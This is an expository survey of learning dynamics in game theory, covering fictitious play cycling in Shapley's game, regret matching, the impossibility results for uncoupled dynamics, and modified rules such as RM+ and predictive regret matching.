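To see why the stays grow, suppose Row has just switched from 2 to 1, so Column has played 1 and 2 equally often, say $M$ times each. Let $T_1$ to $T_4$ be the lengths of the next four stays, at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 2).

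- After the first stay, Column has played 1 a total of $M+T_1$ times.
- Row leaves 1 for 3 when Column's 3s have caught up, so after the second stay there are $M+T_1$ of those too.
- The third stay raises the number of 3s to $M+T_1+T_3$.
- Row leaves 3 for 2 when the 2s have caught up. Column adds to them only during the fourth stay, starting from $M$, so $T_4=T_1+T_3$.

The same calculation, applied to Row's past play, covers the steps at which Column switches. Each stay is therefore as long as the stays one and three before it combined. In whole rounds it is three rounds longer than that sum, because a player switches only when the new action is strictly ahead. If every stay is $\theta$ times as long as the one before, then $\theta^3=\theta^2+1$, which gives $\theta\approx1.466$, the factor Shapley found. A full lap takes $\theta^6$, or almost ten, times as long as the lap before.

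The latest stay thus always makes up about 32% of all rounds so far, and its effect on the averages never shrinks. Each number's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%, while the equilibrium share is 33%. In matching pennies, by contrast, every lap of continuous-time fictitious play takes the same time. Each lap therefore counts for less in the average than the one before, and the frequencies converge.

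Shapley's proof covers a class of games in which the players rank the outcomes in the same way. It does not depend on how ties break or whether the players move in turn, but the starting point matters. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started fictitious play from random mixed strategies, and it reached equilibrium about a third of the time in one game of the class.

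Players can gain little from this kind of convergence. Suppose Row opens with the mixture (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) over the three numbers and Column with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and both count the opening as one round of past play. Play then cycles through (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1) forever. The frequencies approach the even mixture, but neither player wins any of these rounds.

### No regret, and no convergence

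On the six-step loop, the players have almost no external regret. After two laps, or 641 rounds, Row has won 257 times, and always playing 1 would have won 263 times, so his average regret is below 0.01. His total regret rises by one each time he switches, and his switches become exponentially rarer.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that continuous-time fictitious play leaves no regret in any two-player game. While a player uses an action, its total regret stays the same, so its average regret falls. In continuous time that action also keeps the highest regret for as long as he uses it, so his largest average regret falls. When play happens in separate rounds, another action's regret can overtake it by a whole payoff before he reacts. If players switch every round or two, as in the coordination game where fictitious play fails, these losses never become negligible.

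Vanishing regret brings the empirical distribution to the coarse correlated equilibria, but that set is large enough for it to keep moving. In Shapley's game, a distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player wins at least as often as the other plays his favourite number. At the end of a late stay at (2, 1), the distribution is close to this:

| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
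| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8% | 11% | 16% | 24% | 35% |

Row has won about 41% of the time, and Column has played each of 1 and 2 about 41% of the time. Column has won about 59% of the time, and Row has played 2 about 59% of the time. Both conditions therefore hold with equality, and they do so again one stay later, when the percentages have moved on by one column. So the distribution moves around a loop on which every point is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

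These frequencies are far from a Nash equilibrium. If the players drew their numbers independently in the same proportions, Column would average 0.38 but could get 0.59 by always playing 1. In a zero-sum game, such a gap would mean that at least one player had regret, because the players' payoffs cancel and their regrets add up to the duality gap. Here the players together earn 1 in every round, while independent draws would give them only about 0.72 on average.

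### Regret matching as approximate fictitious play

As in the argument for potential games, compare what a regret-matching player's choices would earn against the other player's past frequencies with what the best reply would earn. The shortfall is at most his largest regret, which tends to zero. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this to connect regret matching to fictitious play in every two-player game.

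The connection needs care because an action can be nearly a best reply in every round without ever being an exact one. In one of the paper's examples, Row has a safe action that pays the same whatever Column does and is a best reply to only one mixture of Column's actions, whose probabilities are irrational. Column's past frequencies are rational numbers, so discrete-time fictitious play never uses the safe action after the start. The frequencies still approach that mixture, and a regret-based player facing the same frequencies could choose the safe action in a sizeable share of rounds. In continuous time the frequencies can equal the mixture exactly, so the paper compares regret matching with continuous-time fictitious play.

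Their main theorem describes the set of frequencies that two such players keep returning to. With probability one, continuous fictitious play can move within this set from any point to any other, if we allow arbitrarily small nudges between long stretches of ordinary motion. The theorem covers regret matching and the other smooth potential-based rules that use only actions with positive regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk extend it to multiplicative weights.

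In zero-sum and potential games, every set of this kind consists of Nash equilibria, so the frequencies converge to equilibrium, as other proofs had already shown. Shapley's game has only two such sets, the equilibrium and the hexagon that the six-step loop traces out. The frequencies of two regret-matching players therefore either approach the even mixture or follow the hexagon forever. The theorem does not give the probability of each outcome, but almost every path of continuous fictitious play ends up on the hexagon.

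The correspondence is incomplete. Even if every path of continuous fictitious play converges to equilibrium, small perturbations might still keep regret-based players moving. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk leave open whether this ever happens, and they could not extend the theorem to general games with three or more players.

### The 2001 simulations

Computer scientists had already seen the resemblance in simulations. In *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium* (2001), Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues simulated regret matching and multiplicative weights with a small fixed step size. In the main experiments, the players learned after each round what every action would have earned.

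| Game | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Current strategies converge to the equilibrium |
| Coordination game with three actions | Current strategies converge to a pure equilibrium, not always the best one |
| Cost sharing with 12 actions | Play reaches the pure equilibrium in about 400 rounds with regret matching and 200 with multiplicative weights |
| Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors | Current strategies cycle, and frequencies approach equilibrium |
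| Shapley's game | Current strategies and frequencies both cycle, in ever longer laps |

In matching pennies, the swings in the frequencies shrank from 0.02 after 1,000 rounds to 0.0075 after 10,000, but in Shapley's game they did not shrink. Row's conditional regrets stayed near zero over 20,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, while in Shapley's game three of the six kept returning to positive values. The limiting distribution above also has a positive conditional regret. Row played 2 against 1 in 35% of all rounds and against 2 in only 24%, so his conditional regret from 2 to 1 is about 0.11.

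One rule did not produce these cycles. It used multiplicative weights in blocks of increasing length (1, 2, 3, ... rounds), erasing its history and reducing its step size at the start of each new block. Its conditional regrets in Shapley's game shrank towards zero, probably because no stay can last longer than a block. Around round 20,000 a block has only about 200 rounds, so the stays cannot keep growing in proportion to the whole game.

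The runs were short for a process that slows down this much. After 20,000 rounds, fictitious play is only partway through its fourth lap. The simulations are good evidence that the cycles grow, but they alone could not show that the cycles last forever. For regret matching, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's theorem later narrowed the possibilities to the hexagon and the equilibrium.

### What conditional regret matching changes

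If both players use conditional regret matching, the empirical distribution must approach the set of correlated equilibria, which is much smaller here. For Row to have no reason to deviate from the instruction "1", (1, 1) must be at least as likely as (1, 3). For Column to have no reason to deviate from "3", (1, 3) must be at least as likely as (3, 3). The same reasoning leads around a loop back to (1, 1), so the six combinations where one player wins must be equally likely. Each of the three combinations where nobody wins can be no more likely than any of those six.

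This rules out the ever longer laps, because in a late lap the six combinations have very different shares. Each number's share of a player's choices must end up between 25% and 43%, and the two players must win equally often, between 33% and 50% of the time. The convergence theorem does not show that the shares stop moving within these limits. Since the game has no pure equilibrium, the players never stop switching.

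### Does cycling cost the players anything?

Cycling in Shapley's game gives each player an average payoff between 0.41 and 0.59 on the hexagon, more than the 0.33 they get at equilibrium. Two Hannan-consistent players can't do worse than equilibrium in this game in the long run. Column must play one of the three numbers at least ⅓ of the time, so Row would average at least ⅓ by always playing that number. Hannan consistency means Row does at least as well as that. The same holds for Column.

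Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, generalise this argument. They prove that in continuous-time fictitious play, each player's average payoff approaches the payoff of a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past play. If a player's equilibrium payoff is no higher than the lowest payoff his opponent could hold him to, fictitious play must do at least as well in the long run.

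One of their families of games changes Shapley's payoffs with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Row earns $\beta$ instead of 0 in the three cells where nobody wins, and Column loses $\beta$ whenever Row matches him. Every path of fictitious play that does not stay at equilibrium eventually gives both players a higher average payoff than equilibrium does. For some value of $\beta$, play settles into a loop on which both players are better off than at equilibrium at every moment.

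In these games, the Nash equilibrium is also the only correlated equilibrium, so players who use conditional regret matching end up with the equilibrium payoffs. Both players earn less this way than they would if they cycled and met only the weaker condition of no external regret.

Three players can also gain from a cycle. In a game introduced by James Jordan in 1993, each player shows a coin. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Fictitious play cycles through the six combinations in which two players win and avoids the two in which everyone loses. If the players tossed fair coins instead, only 1.5 of them would win on average. In related games, according to Boone and Piliouras, cycles can beat the best Nash equilibrium by an arbitrarily large amount.

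Cycling can also leave both players worse off than at equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien generated three-by-three games at random until they found one in which almost every starting point led to an eight-step loop that paid both players less than equilibrium at all times. With the equilibrium payoffs set to zero, one player's payoff stayed around −0.5 and the other's around −0.25. Such games were hard to find, and they conjecture that at most 1% of games with payoffs between 0 and 1 behave this way.

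The comparison also depends on payoffs that don't affect learning. If Row receives a bonus that depends only on Column's action, the bonus is the same for all of Row's own actions, so it changes how much he earns at each point of the cycle without changing his regrets, his best replies or the course of play. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that for every game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, adding suitable bonuses of this kind makes fictitious play better than equilibrium for both players. We therefore can't tell from the path of play alone whether the players would prefer an equilibrium.

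Some learning rules can do better than avoid regret. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) studies two-player learning that puts extra weight on the latest payoffs. Either the players come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point, or both players' total regrets keep falling further below zero, so that each earns strictly more than any fixed action would have earned. Regret matching cannot produce the second outcome once a player has a positive regret, because that player will always have one from then on.

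### Which cycles are stable

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* gives a test for whether a given loop attracts nearby play in games with any number of players. It covers continuous-time fictitious play and the replicator equation.

While play stays at one combination, the total that each action would have earned grows at a constant rate, so a matrix maps the totals at one switch to the totals at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all the steps gives one matrix for a full lap. The loop is stable if this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue and if play that starts from the matching eigenvector follows the loop, spending some time at every step. That eigenvalue is always greater than 1, and each lap lasts longer than the one before by that factor. In Shapley's game it is $\theta^6$. Testing a given loop takes polynomial time, though finding a stable loop may be harder.

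A loop that passes the test is stable under both dynamics, even though fictitious play jumps between pure actions and the replicator equation changes probabilities smoothly. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) had already linked the two by showing that in several games the time averages of the replicator equation behave in the long run like fictitious play.

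The test is unnecessary if the only way any player can gain by switching is to move to the next step of the loop. Such a loop is stable whatever the sizes of the payoffs. The loops in Shapley's and Jordan's games are both of this kind. Four-step loops, like the one in matching pennies, are an exception because their laps do not grow. Play can follow them forever, but the averages converge to an equilibrium.

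None of this was proved for regret matching directly. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's theorem suggests that regret matching can follow the same loops in two-player games, but it does not give the probability of this happening.

### Chaotic play

Play need not follow a loop. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) studies the family with the parameter $\beta$ and shows that Shapley's loop exists only up to a critical value of about 0.62. Beyond it, fictitious play can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths.

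Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that chaotic play can pass the strictest of the usual regret tests. They took a known chaotic system of three players with two actions each and gave every player an identical twin. Under the replicator equation, twins who start with the same strategy continue to share one, and the strategies of all six players move chaotically. Yet conditional regret shrinks like $1/T$, and the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Pairs of players still choose certain combinations more often than they would if they played independently, so the empirical distribution of joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

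This chaos requires twins with exactly equal starting strategies, and such starting points have probability zero if the players choose at random. In the simulations, a tiny difference between the twins grew until play left the chaotic region and approached one of several simpler cycles. Which cycle it reached depended on the exact difference.

The same paper gives an example in which instability greatly increases travel times. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads, and the travel time on each is the $p$-th power of its share of the traffic. An even split gives everyone a time of $(1/2)^p$. If all drivers crowd onto one road and then all switch to the other, everyone's time is 1, which is $2^p$ times as long. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules can produce average travel times this high when drivers react strongly to delays. These drivers have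 regret, since anyone who stayed on one road would halve their average time. The usual regret guarantees need smaller steps, which must become very small when travel times rise steeply with traffic.

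## What has been proved about reaching Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, regret matching circles the equilibrium, and in Shapley's game even its average play can fail to reach it. These examples leave open whether another rule that requires no more of the players could do better. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule within a broad class reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. Regret matching lies just outside that class, so it takes further argument to determine how much the theorem implies for it.

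### The class of rules

The theorem concerns continuous time. Each player's mixed strategy changes at a rate that depends on everybody's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs:

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i).$$

The rule is uncoupled because the other players' payoffs $u_j$ do not appear in $F_i$. The functions $F_i$ must be smooth, involve no randomness and stay the same over time. The class even includes rules that move players towards worse replies.

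Reaching Nash equilibrium is trivial if the learning rule need not be uncoupled. If $x^*$ is the game's equilibrium, the rule $\dot x=x^*-x$ always converges to it, but a player needs everybody's payoffs to calculate $x^*$.

Hart and Mas-Colell consider only games with a single Nash equilibrium, which is the most favourable case. A rule succeeds on a family of such games if, in each game, play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point and small deviations die out exponentially. They give an example of a game for which no uncoupled rule succeeds on all nearby games, however small the neighbourhood.

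### Three players who want to differ

Each of three players shows one side of a coin. Player 1 earns 1 if his coin differs from player 2's, player 2 earns 1 if his differs from player 3's, and player 3 earns 1 if his differs from player 1's. A player who doesn't earn 1 earns 0. This is Jordan's game with heads and tails swapped on one player's coin. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and is indifferent between them.

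If player 3 instead earns 1.5 rather than 1 when he shows heads and player 1 shows tails, he is indifferent only if player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6, so the new equilibrium is $(0.6,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. A successful rule must leave all three players at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and his rule depends on nothing else about the game, so he must also stay at rest at $(0.6,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in the original game, where this point is not an equilibrium.

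Other changes to player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to any value $y$ near one half, so in the original game player 1's strategy does not change at any point $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Near the equilibrium, the speed at which his strategy changes therefore does not depend on the strategy itself. If we change player 2's payoffs as well, the same argument shows that player 1's speed does not depend on player 3's strategy either, so it can depend only on player 2's.

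The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with a row for each player's speed and a column for each player's strategy. Here it must have the form

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&c&0\\0&0&d\\e&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's eigenvalues are the growth rates of small deviations, and a deviation dies out only if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Since the trace is zero, the real parts cannot all be negative, and the rule fails.

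The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$, which also shows how it fails. If each player moves away from the next player's favourite face, $c$, $d$ and $e$ are all negative. One eigenvalue is then negative, and the other two produce a widening spiral. Each turn multiplies a small deviation by $e^{2\pi/\sqrt3}$, or about 38, however fast the players react. Matching pennies also has a zero trace, but with two players the eigenvalues can be purely imaginary, which gives loops that neither grow nor shrink.

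If $cde$ is zero, all the eigenvalues are zero and the calculation is inconclusive. The theorem excludes such rules by requiring exponential convergence, so it leaves open whether they could converge much more slowly.

Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows that the result does not depend on indifference. Two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best reply is to stand twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The only equilibrium has both at the centre, and it is strict. An uncoupled player cannot rule out that the other prefers to stay where he is, so a successful rule must take a player to his best reply whenever the other stands still. If both players keep heading for their best replies near the centre, they move away from it.

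### What the theorem covers

In earlier examples of learning rules failing to reach Nash equilibrium, starting with Shapley's, players moved roughly towards better replies. Hart and Mas-Colell drop that assumption and trace the failure to players not knowing their opponents' payoffs. Rules can succeed when the type of game supplies that information, as in two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows his own payoffs also knows his opponent's.

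Uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

Regret matching is uncoupled, but the theorem does not cover it, even with expected payoffs and continuous time. The same mixed strategy changes more slowly when the regrets behind it are larger, so the current strategies alone do not determine how play changes.

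The argument can still be carried over to the three-player game. Let $x$ be a player's probability of heads, $S$ the sum of his two regrets, and $D$ the amount by which heads currently pays more than tails. While both regrets are positive,

$$\dot x=\frac{D\left[x^2+(1-x)^2\right]}{S},\qquad \dot S=D(1-2x).$$

$D$ depends only on the next player's strategy, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is again zero. Small deviations from the even mixture do not change the sums $S$ to first order, because $D$ and $1-2x$ are both zero there. The sums therefore add three zero eigenvalues. The other three eigenvalues are the cube roots of $-1/(S_1S_2S_3)$, where $S_i$ is player $i$'s sum. Two of these have positive real parts, so regret matching spirals away from this equilibrium as well.

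### What extra memory can repair

Accumulated regrets are one kind of memory, and other kinds do help players reach Nash equilibrium. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026), the players have additional internal variables that process the stream of payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma note that an earlier rule of this sort reached the equilibrium of the three-player game by anticipating payoffs.

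Suppose the players follow the replicator equation, but each reacts to a forecast equal to the current payoffs plus $\gamma$ times their rate of change. Without the forecast, play spirals away from the Nash equilibrium. If the players estimate the rate of change quickly enough, small deviations from the equilibrium die out for any $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. With a smaller $\gamma$, the forecast is too weak to stop the spiral, and with a larger one, the players' forecasts amplify changes in one another.

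The zero-trace argument no longer applies when the dynamics include memory. The rate at which a player's strategy changes still doesn't depend on that strategy, but the Jacobian now has extra rows and columns for the memory. A memory that fades adds negative entries to the diagonal, so the trace can be negative.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that every isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition is locally stable under some uncoupled rule with memory. The condition holds in almost all games. Their proof treats the players as separate controllers of one system, each seeing only his own measurements, and uses a known criterion for when such controllers can stabilize the system together. The same rule also works in all sufficiently similar games. But play must start close to the equilibrium, and the right rule depends on the game.

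No single rule of this kind works in every game. Toonsi and Shamma compare two four-player games in which each player keeps the same payoff table but who faces whom changes. In one, player 1 responds to player 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. In the other, players 1 and 4 face each other, and so do 2 and 3. In their example each player has four actions, and mixing evenly over them is an equilibrium of both games.

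For a rule to be stable in both games, the determinants of the two Jacobians, which are the products of their eigenvalues, must have the same sign. But exchanging the columns for players 2 and 4 turns one Jacobian into the other. Each player has three free probabilities, so this takes three column swaps, each of which reverses the sign of the determinant. A rule that is stable in one game is therefore unstable in the other. The players cannot adapt to the difference, because they react only to their own payoffs and cannot tell who is producing them.

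Some equilibria can be reached only by learning rules that behave badly in other settings. For example, Toonsi and Shamma construct a pair of rules that converge to the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, even when both players start by playing A with probability 75%. When the first player's rule runs in isolation, however, its memory grows without limit. If A always yields 1 and B always yields 0, the player ends up playing B with near certainty.

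His average regret then approaches 1, so he is not Hannan-consistent. Toonsi and Shamma show that, for the usual learning rules, any added memory that stabilises this equilibrium must be unstable by itself. In zero-sum games, by contrast, a stable memory is enough to stabilise a fully mixed equilibrium, at least when it is added to a form of gradient learning.

None of these theorems covers regret matching, because they require a memory that does not depend on the player's own strategy, and a regret includes what the player has earned. The impossibility result also requires the memory to have a unique resting state, but regret matching has many, since regrets of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both produce an even mixture.

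### Only strict equilibria attract regularised learners

An equilibrium is stable if play that starts nearby stays nearby, and attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it. Earlier work had shown that every strict equilibrium is both stable and attracting under regularised learning in continuous time. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that only strict equilibria are both, assuming that at equilibrium every unused action has a strictly lower payoff than the ones in use. This assumption holds in almost all games.

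The proof, like that of the recurrence theorem, relies on the dynamics preserving volume in the space of score differences. Flokas and colleagues show that they do so in every game. A fully mixed strategy corresponds to a single point in this space. If that point were stable and attracting, a cloud of starting points around it would shrink to it, so volume would not be preserved.

The contradiction does not arise at a strict equilibrium, because pure strategies correspond to unbounded regions of score differences. The score differences can keep growing, with no loss of volume, while the strategies converge. If only some players randomise at an equilibrium, or some actions are unused, Flokas and colleagues apply the fully mixed result to the smaller game with only the actions in use.

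In the coordination game, volume stays constant but play does not cycle. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the players' score differences in favour of A. Under continuous-time multiplicative weights near the mixed equilibrium, the sum $D_1+D_2$ grows at the same rate as the difference $D_1-D_2$ shrinks. A small square of starting points therefore becomes a long thin strip with the same area. Players who start with exactly opposite score differences, $D_1=-D_2$, reach the mixed equilibrium, but all others end up at (A, A) or (B, B).

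Flokas and colleagues also consider stable sets larger than a point. For multiplicative weights and similar rules, which never reduce a probability to zero, every stable and attracting set contains a combination of pure actions. The closed loops of matching pennies don't contain one, and they aren't attracting, because play that starts slightly off one loop follows a different loop.

This work covers only relatives of regret matching, because regret matching itself does not preserve volume. But one half of the result is easy to check directly for regret matching. Suppose each player has positive total regret only for his action in a strict equilibrium. Then each player plays that action with certainty, its regret stays the same, and all other regrets fall further, so play never leaves the equilibrium.

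Boone and Mertikopoulos recount that other researchers later extended the equivalence between strict and attracting equilibria to discrete rounds, optimistic rules and players who see only their own payoffs. They also find that when no single point attracts play, the sets of actions that do are those closed under better replies. A player who leaves such a set while the others stay inside gets a lower payoff.

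For example, matching pennies could have a third action, hiding the coin, and a player who uses it loses 5. Heads and tails then form a closed set. The probability that regularised learners hide their coins falls to zero, but their play need not converge within the set. With multiplicative weights they approach the set at a geometric rate, and with projection-based rules such as gradient descent they reach it in finitely many rounds.

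In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) weaken the notion of stability instead. They call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if small deviations from it neither grow nor shrink at first order, whatever direction of improvement each player favours. The equilibrium of matching pennies is uniformly stable, but the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is not.

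In each round, the learners move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a smoothed best reply. The smoothing creates a rest point close to the equilibrium. If the equilibrium and all nearby strategies are uniformly stable and $\eta$ is small enough, play that starts close enough converges to this rest point. Less smoothing brings the rest point closer to the equilibrium but requires a smaller $\eta$ and therefore more rounds. The overall error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some forms of smoothing fail for every $\eta$.

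So and Ma show that near an equilibrium whose whole neighbourhood is uniformly stable, the players cannot all gain by moving together, once we remove the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. In the coordination game, for example, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and both players would gain by moving from it to (A, A).

The converse fails. In the three-player game, let $w_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads minus one half. The players' gains are $-2w_1w_2$, $-2w_2w_3$ and $-2w_3w_1$. Their product is never positive, so the three players cannot all gain at once, yet the equilibrium at $w_1 = w_2 = w_3 = 0$ is unstable. The convergence theorem of So and Ma does not cover regret matching, which has no smoothing that would create such a rest point.

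### A game whose equilibria form a ring

All the barriers so far depend on what players know or on the type of rule they use. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found a barrier that remains even if the players know each other's payoffs. They use a game from Kohlberg and Mertens, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
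| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left). Only one player's action changes between each cell in this list and the next, and between the last and the first. Every mixture of two neighbouring cells is also an equilibrium, and the game has no others. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided ring in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

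Suppose some continuous, deterministic rule led from every starting point to this ring. A rubber band lying along the ring could be shrunk to a point through the space of mixed strategies, because that space has no holes. Applying the rule to every stage of the shrinking, for long enough to bring all the points close to the ring, would then shrink the band to a point without it ever leaving the neighbourhood of the ring. This is impossible because the ring has a hole.

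Milionis and colleagues make this precise using the Conley index, a tool from topology. They conclude that under any such rule, some starting points never lead to equilibrium, though these may be few. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the result extends to approximate equilibria, where players could gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. For a smaller tolerance, such as 0.03, it also holds for all games with payoffs close to those in the table.

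For exact equilibrium, however, the obstacle disappears in games whose equilibria are separate points. Under a rule from Milionis and colleagues for these games, play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to what the players could gain by deviating, so it stops only at equilibria. But someone must first compute the chosen equilibrium from all the players' payoffs, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

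The theorem does not cover regret matching. It excludes rules that use random draws or the history of play, and regret matching does both.

### How long any uncoupled rule must take

Regret matching does face a limit on how quickly it can reach equilibrium. Uncoupled players learn about each other's payoffs only through each other's actions, so they get a limited amount of information each round. If finding an equilibrium requires a great deal of information, it must take many rounds. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, used this idea to prove lower bounds on the number of rounds for every uncoupled rule, including those with random draws and unlimited memory.

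Their bounds hold for some fixed level of approximation $\varepsilon$:

- In some two-player games with $N$ actions each, reaching an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes a number of rounds that grows at least like a power of $N$.
- In some games with $n$ players and two actions each, it takes a number of rounds exponential in $n$. This is true even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily.

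The hard games are built on the problem of finding where a path ends in a large network. One player has a long list of clues for each point on the network and the other knows which clues matter, so they can find the next step only by combining their information. Babichenko and Rubinstein set the payoffs so that every approximate equilibrium reveals where a path ends, and finding such an end requires a long exchange.

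Correlated equilibrium is far easier to approach than Nash equilibrium. If every player has two actions and uses regret matching, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player's expected largest regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.01, regardless of the number of players. With two actions, small external regrets imply small conditional regrets, so the record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium.

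The lower bounds apply to any equilibrium that players could compute from the record of play, so they cover average strategies as well as current ones. But they are worst cases over all games, and they apply only when the approximation to equilibrium must be close. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that under a much looser standard, where a player could still gain up to about 0.38 by switching strategies, two players need very little communication even in large games.

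### Random search does reach equilibrium

Uncoupled players can still find equilibria by trial and error. In Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. Under one rule that achieves this, each player repeats their last action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best reply, and otherwise picks any action at random.

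Once the players have played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever. Until then, there is always a positive chance that they will play one twice in a row within the next few rounds, so they eventually do.

Players who remember only one round fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games, according to the summary of the classical results in Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. A player who is already best-replying has to stay put, since he cannot rule out that the current round is an equilibrium. Only dissatisfied players move, and in some games they cannot reach an equilibrium unless the others move too.

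The search takes a long time in large games. If there are $K$ combinations of actions and only one pure equilibrium, random play needs about $K^2+K$ rounds to hit it twice in a row. That is 90 rounds for two players with three actions each, and about a million for ten players with two actions each.

The rule is also not Hannan consistent. Suppose Row uses it in matching pennies, where he wins if the coins match, and Column shows heads until both players have shown heads twice in a row. Row is then certain to show heads again, so Column shows tails once and starts over. Row shows heads or tails with equal probability until both players have shown heads twice in a row, which takes six rounds on average, and he always loses the next round. He therefore averages −1/7 per round. Always showing heads would have earned him 5/7, so his average regret is 6/7 and does not shrink toward zero.

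Mixed equilibria need a different kind of search, such as Foster and Young's regret testing, which divides time into long blocks. Each player uses one mixed strategy throughout each block, apart from occasional experiments with other actions. If the experiments show that some action would have given a noticeably higher payoff, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random for the next block. Otherwise the player usually keeps the old one.

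The player doesn't need to see the others' actions, or even know that there are others. With suitable settings, play is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong note that a later rule called trial and error gives similar guarantees with as little information. But Babichenko proved that when players see only their own payoffs, no rule can guarantee that they reach an exact pure equilibrium, even if the guarantee only has to cover almost all games that have one.

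A rough calculation for matching pennies shows how long the search takes. Suppose we want neither player to be able to gain more than about 0.1. Both probabilities must then be within 0.05 of one half, which two randomly drawn probabilities achieve once in 100 tries on average. Payoffs of +1 and −1 are so noisy that each try needs a block of several hundred rounds to detect a gain of 0.1. The search therefore takes tens of thousands of rounds, even in one of the smallest games. If ten players each had to draw a probability from an interval that narrow at the same time, the chance per try would be one in ten billion.

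Regret testing can also leave a player with large regret. In matching pennies, a hostile Column can use the start of each block to find out which face Row favours, then show the opposite for the rest of the block. Row's regret is then large, so he draws a new probability $p$ for the next block. He loses $|2p-1|$ per round, which averages one half when he draws $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Always showing one of the faces would have earned him at least 0, so his average regret stays near one half or above, however long the game lasts.

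## Computer experiments with regret matching and its modified versions

When two players use regret matching in matching pennies, their current strategies spiral away from equilibrium. Computer scientists have modified the rule in several ways, mostly to compute equilibria faster, and under some of the modified versions the strategies settle. The earliest changes were clipping, prediction and alternating updates.

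### Clipping, prediction and taking turns

Suppose action A earns 1 and action B earns 0 for 1,000 rounds, after which the payoffs swap. A player starts with an even mixture and learns from expected payoffs. After round 1 his regrets are ½ for A and −½ for B, so he starts playing only A. B's regret then falls by 1 per round and reaches −999.5 by the swap. After the swap it rises by 1 per round, so he plays A for another 1,000 rounds before B's regret becomes positive.

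RM+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, raises negative regret totals to zero at the end of every round. In the example, B's total is 0 at the swap and 1 a round later, and the player then chooses B with probability ⅔. This clipping can only raise the totals, so a player's true regret never exceeds the clipped total, which still grows no faster than $\sqrt T$.

In predictive RM+ (PRM+), the player assumes that the next round will resemble the last one. He adds the latest round's regrets to his totals a second time, uses these adjusted totals to choose his strategy, and then discards the addition. One round after the swap, the adjusted totals are ½ for A and 2 for B, so he plays B with probability 0.8.

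With alternating updates, Row changes his strategy first in each round, and Column learns from Row's new strategy before changing his own. Programs often combine this with clipping and prediction.

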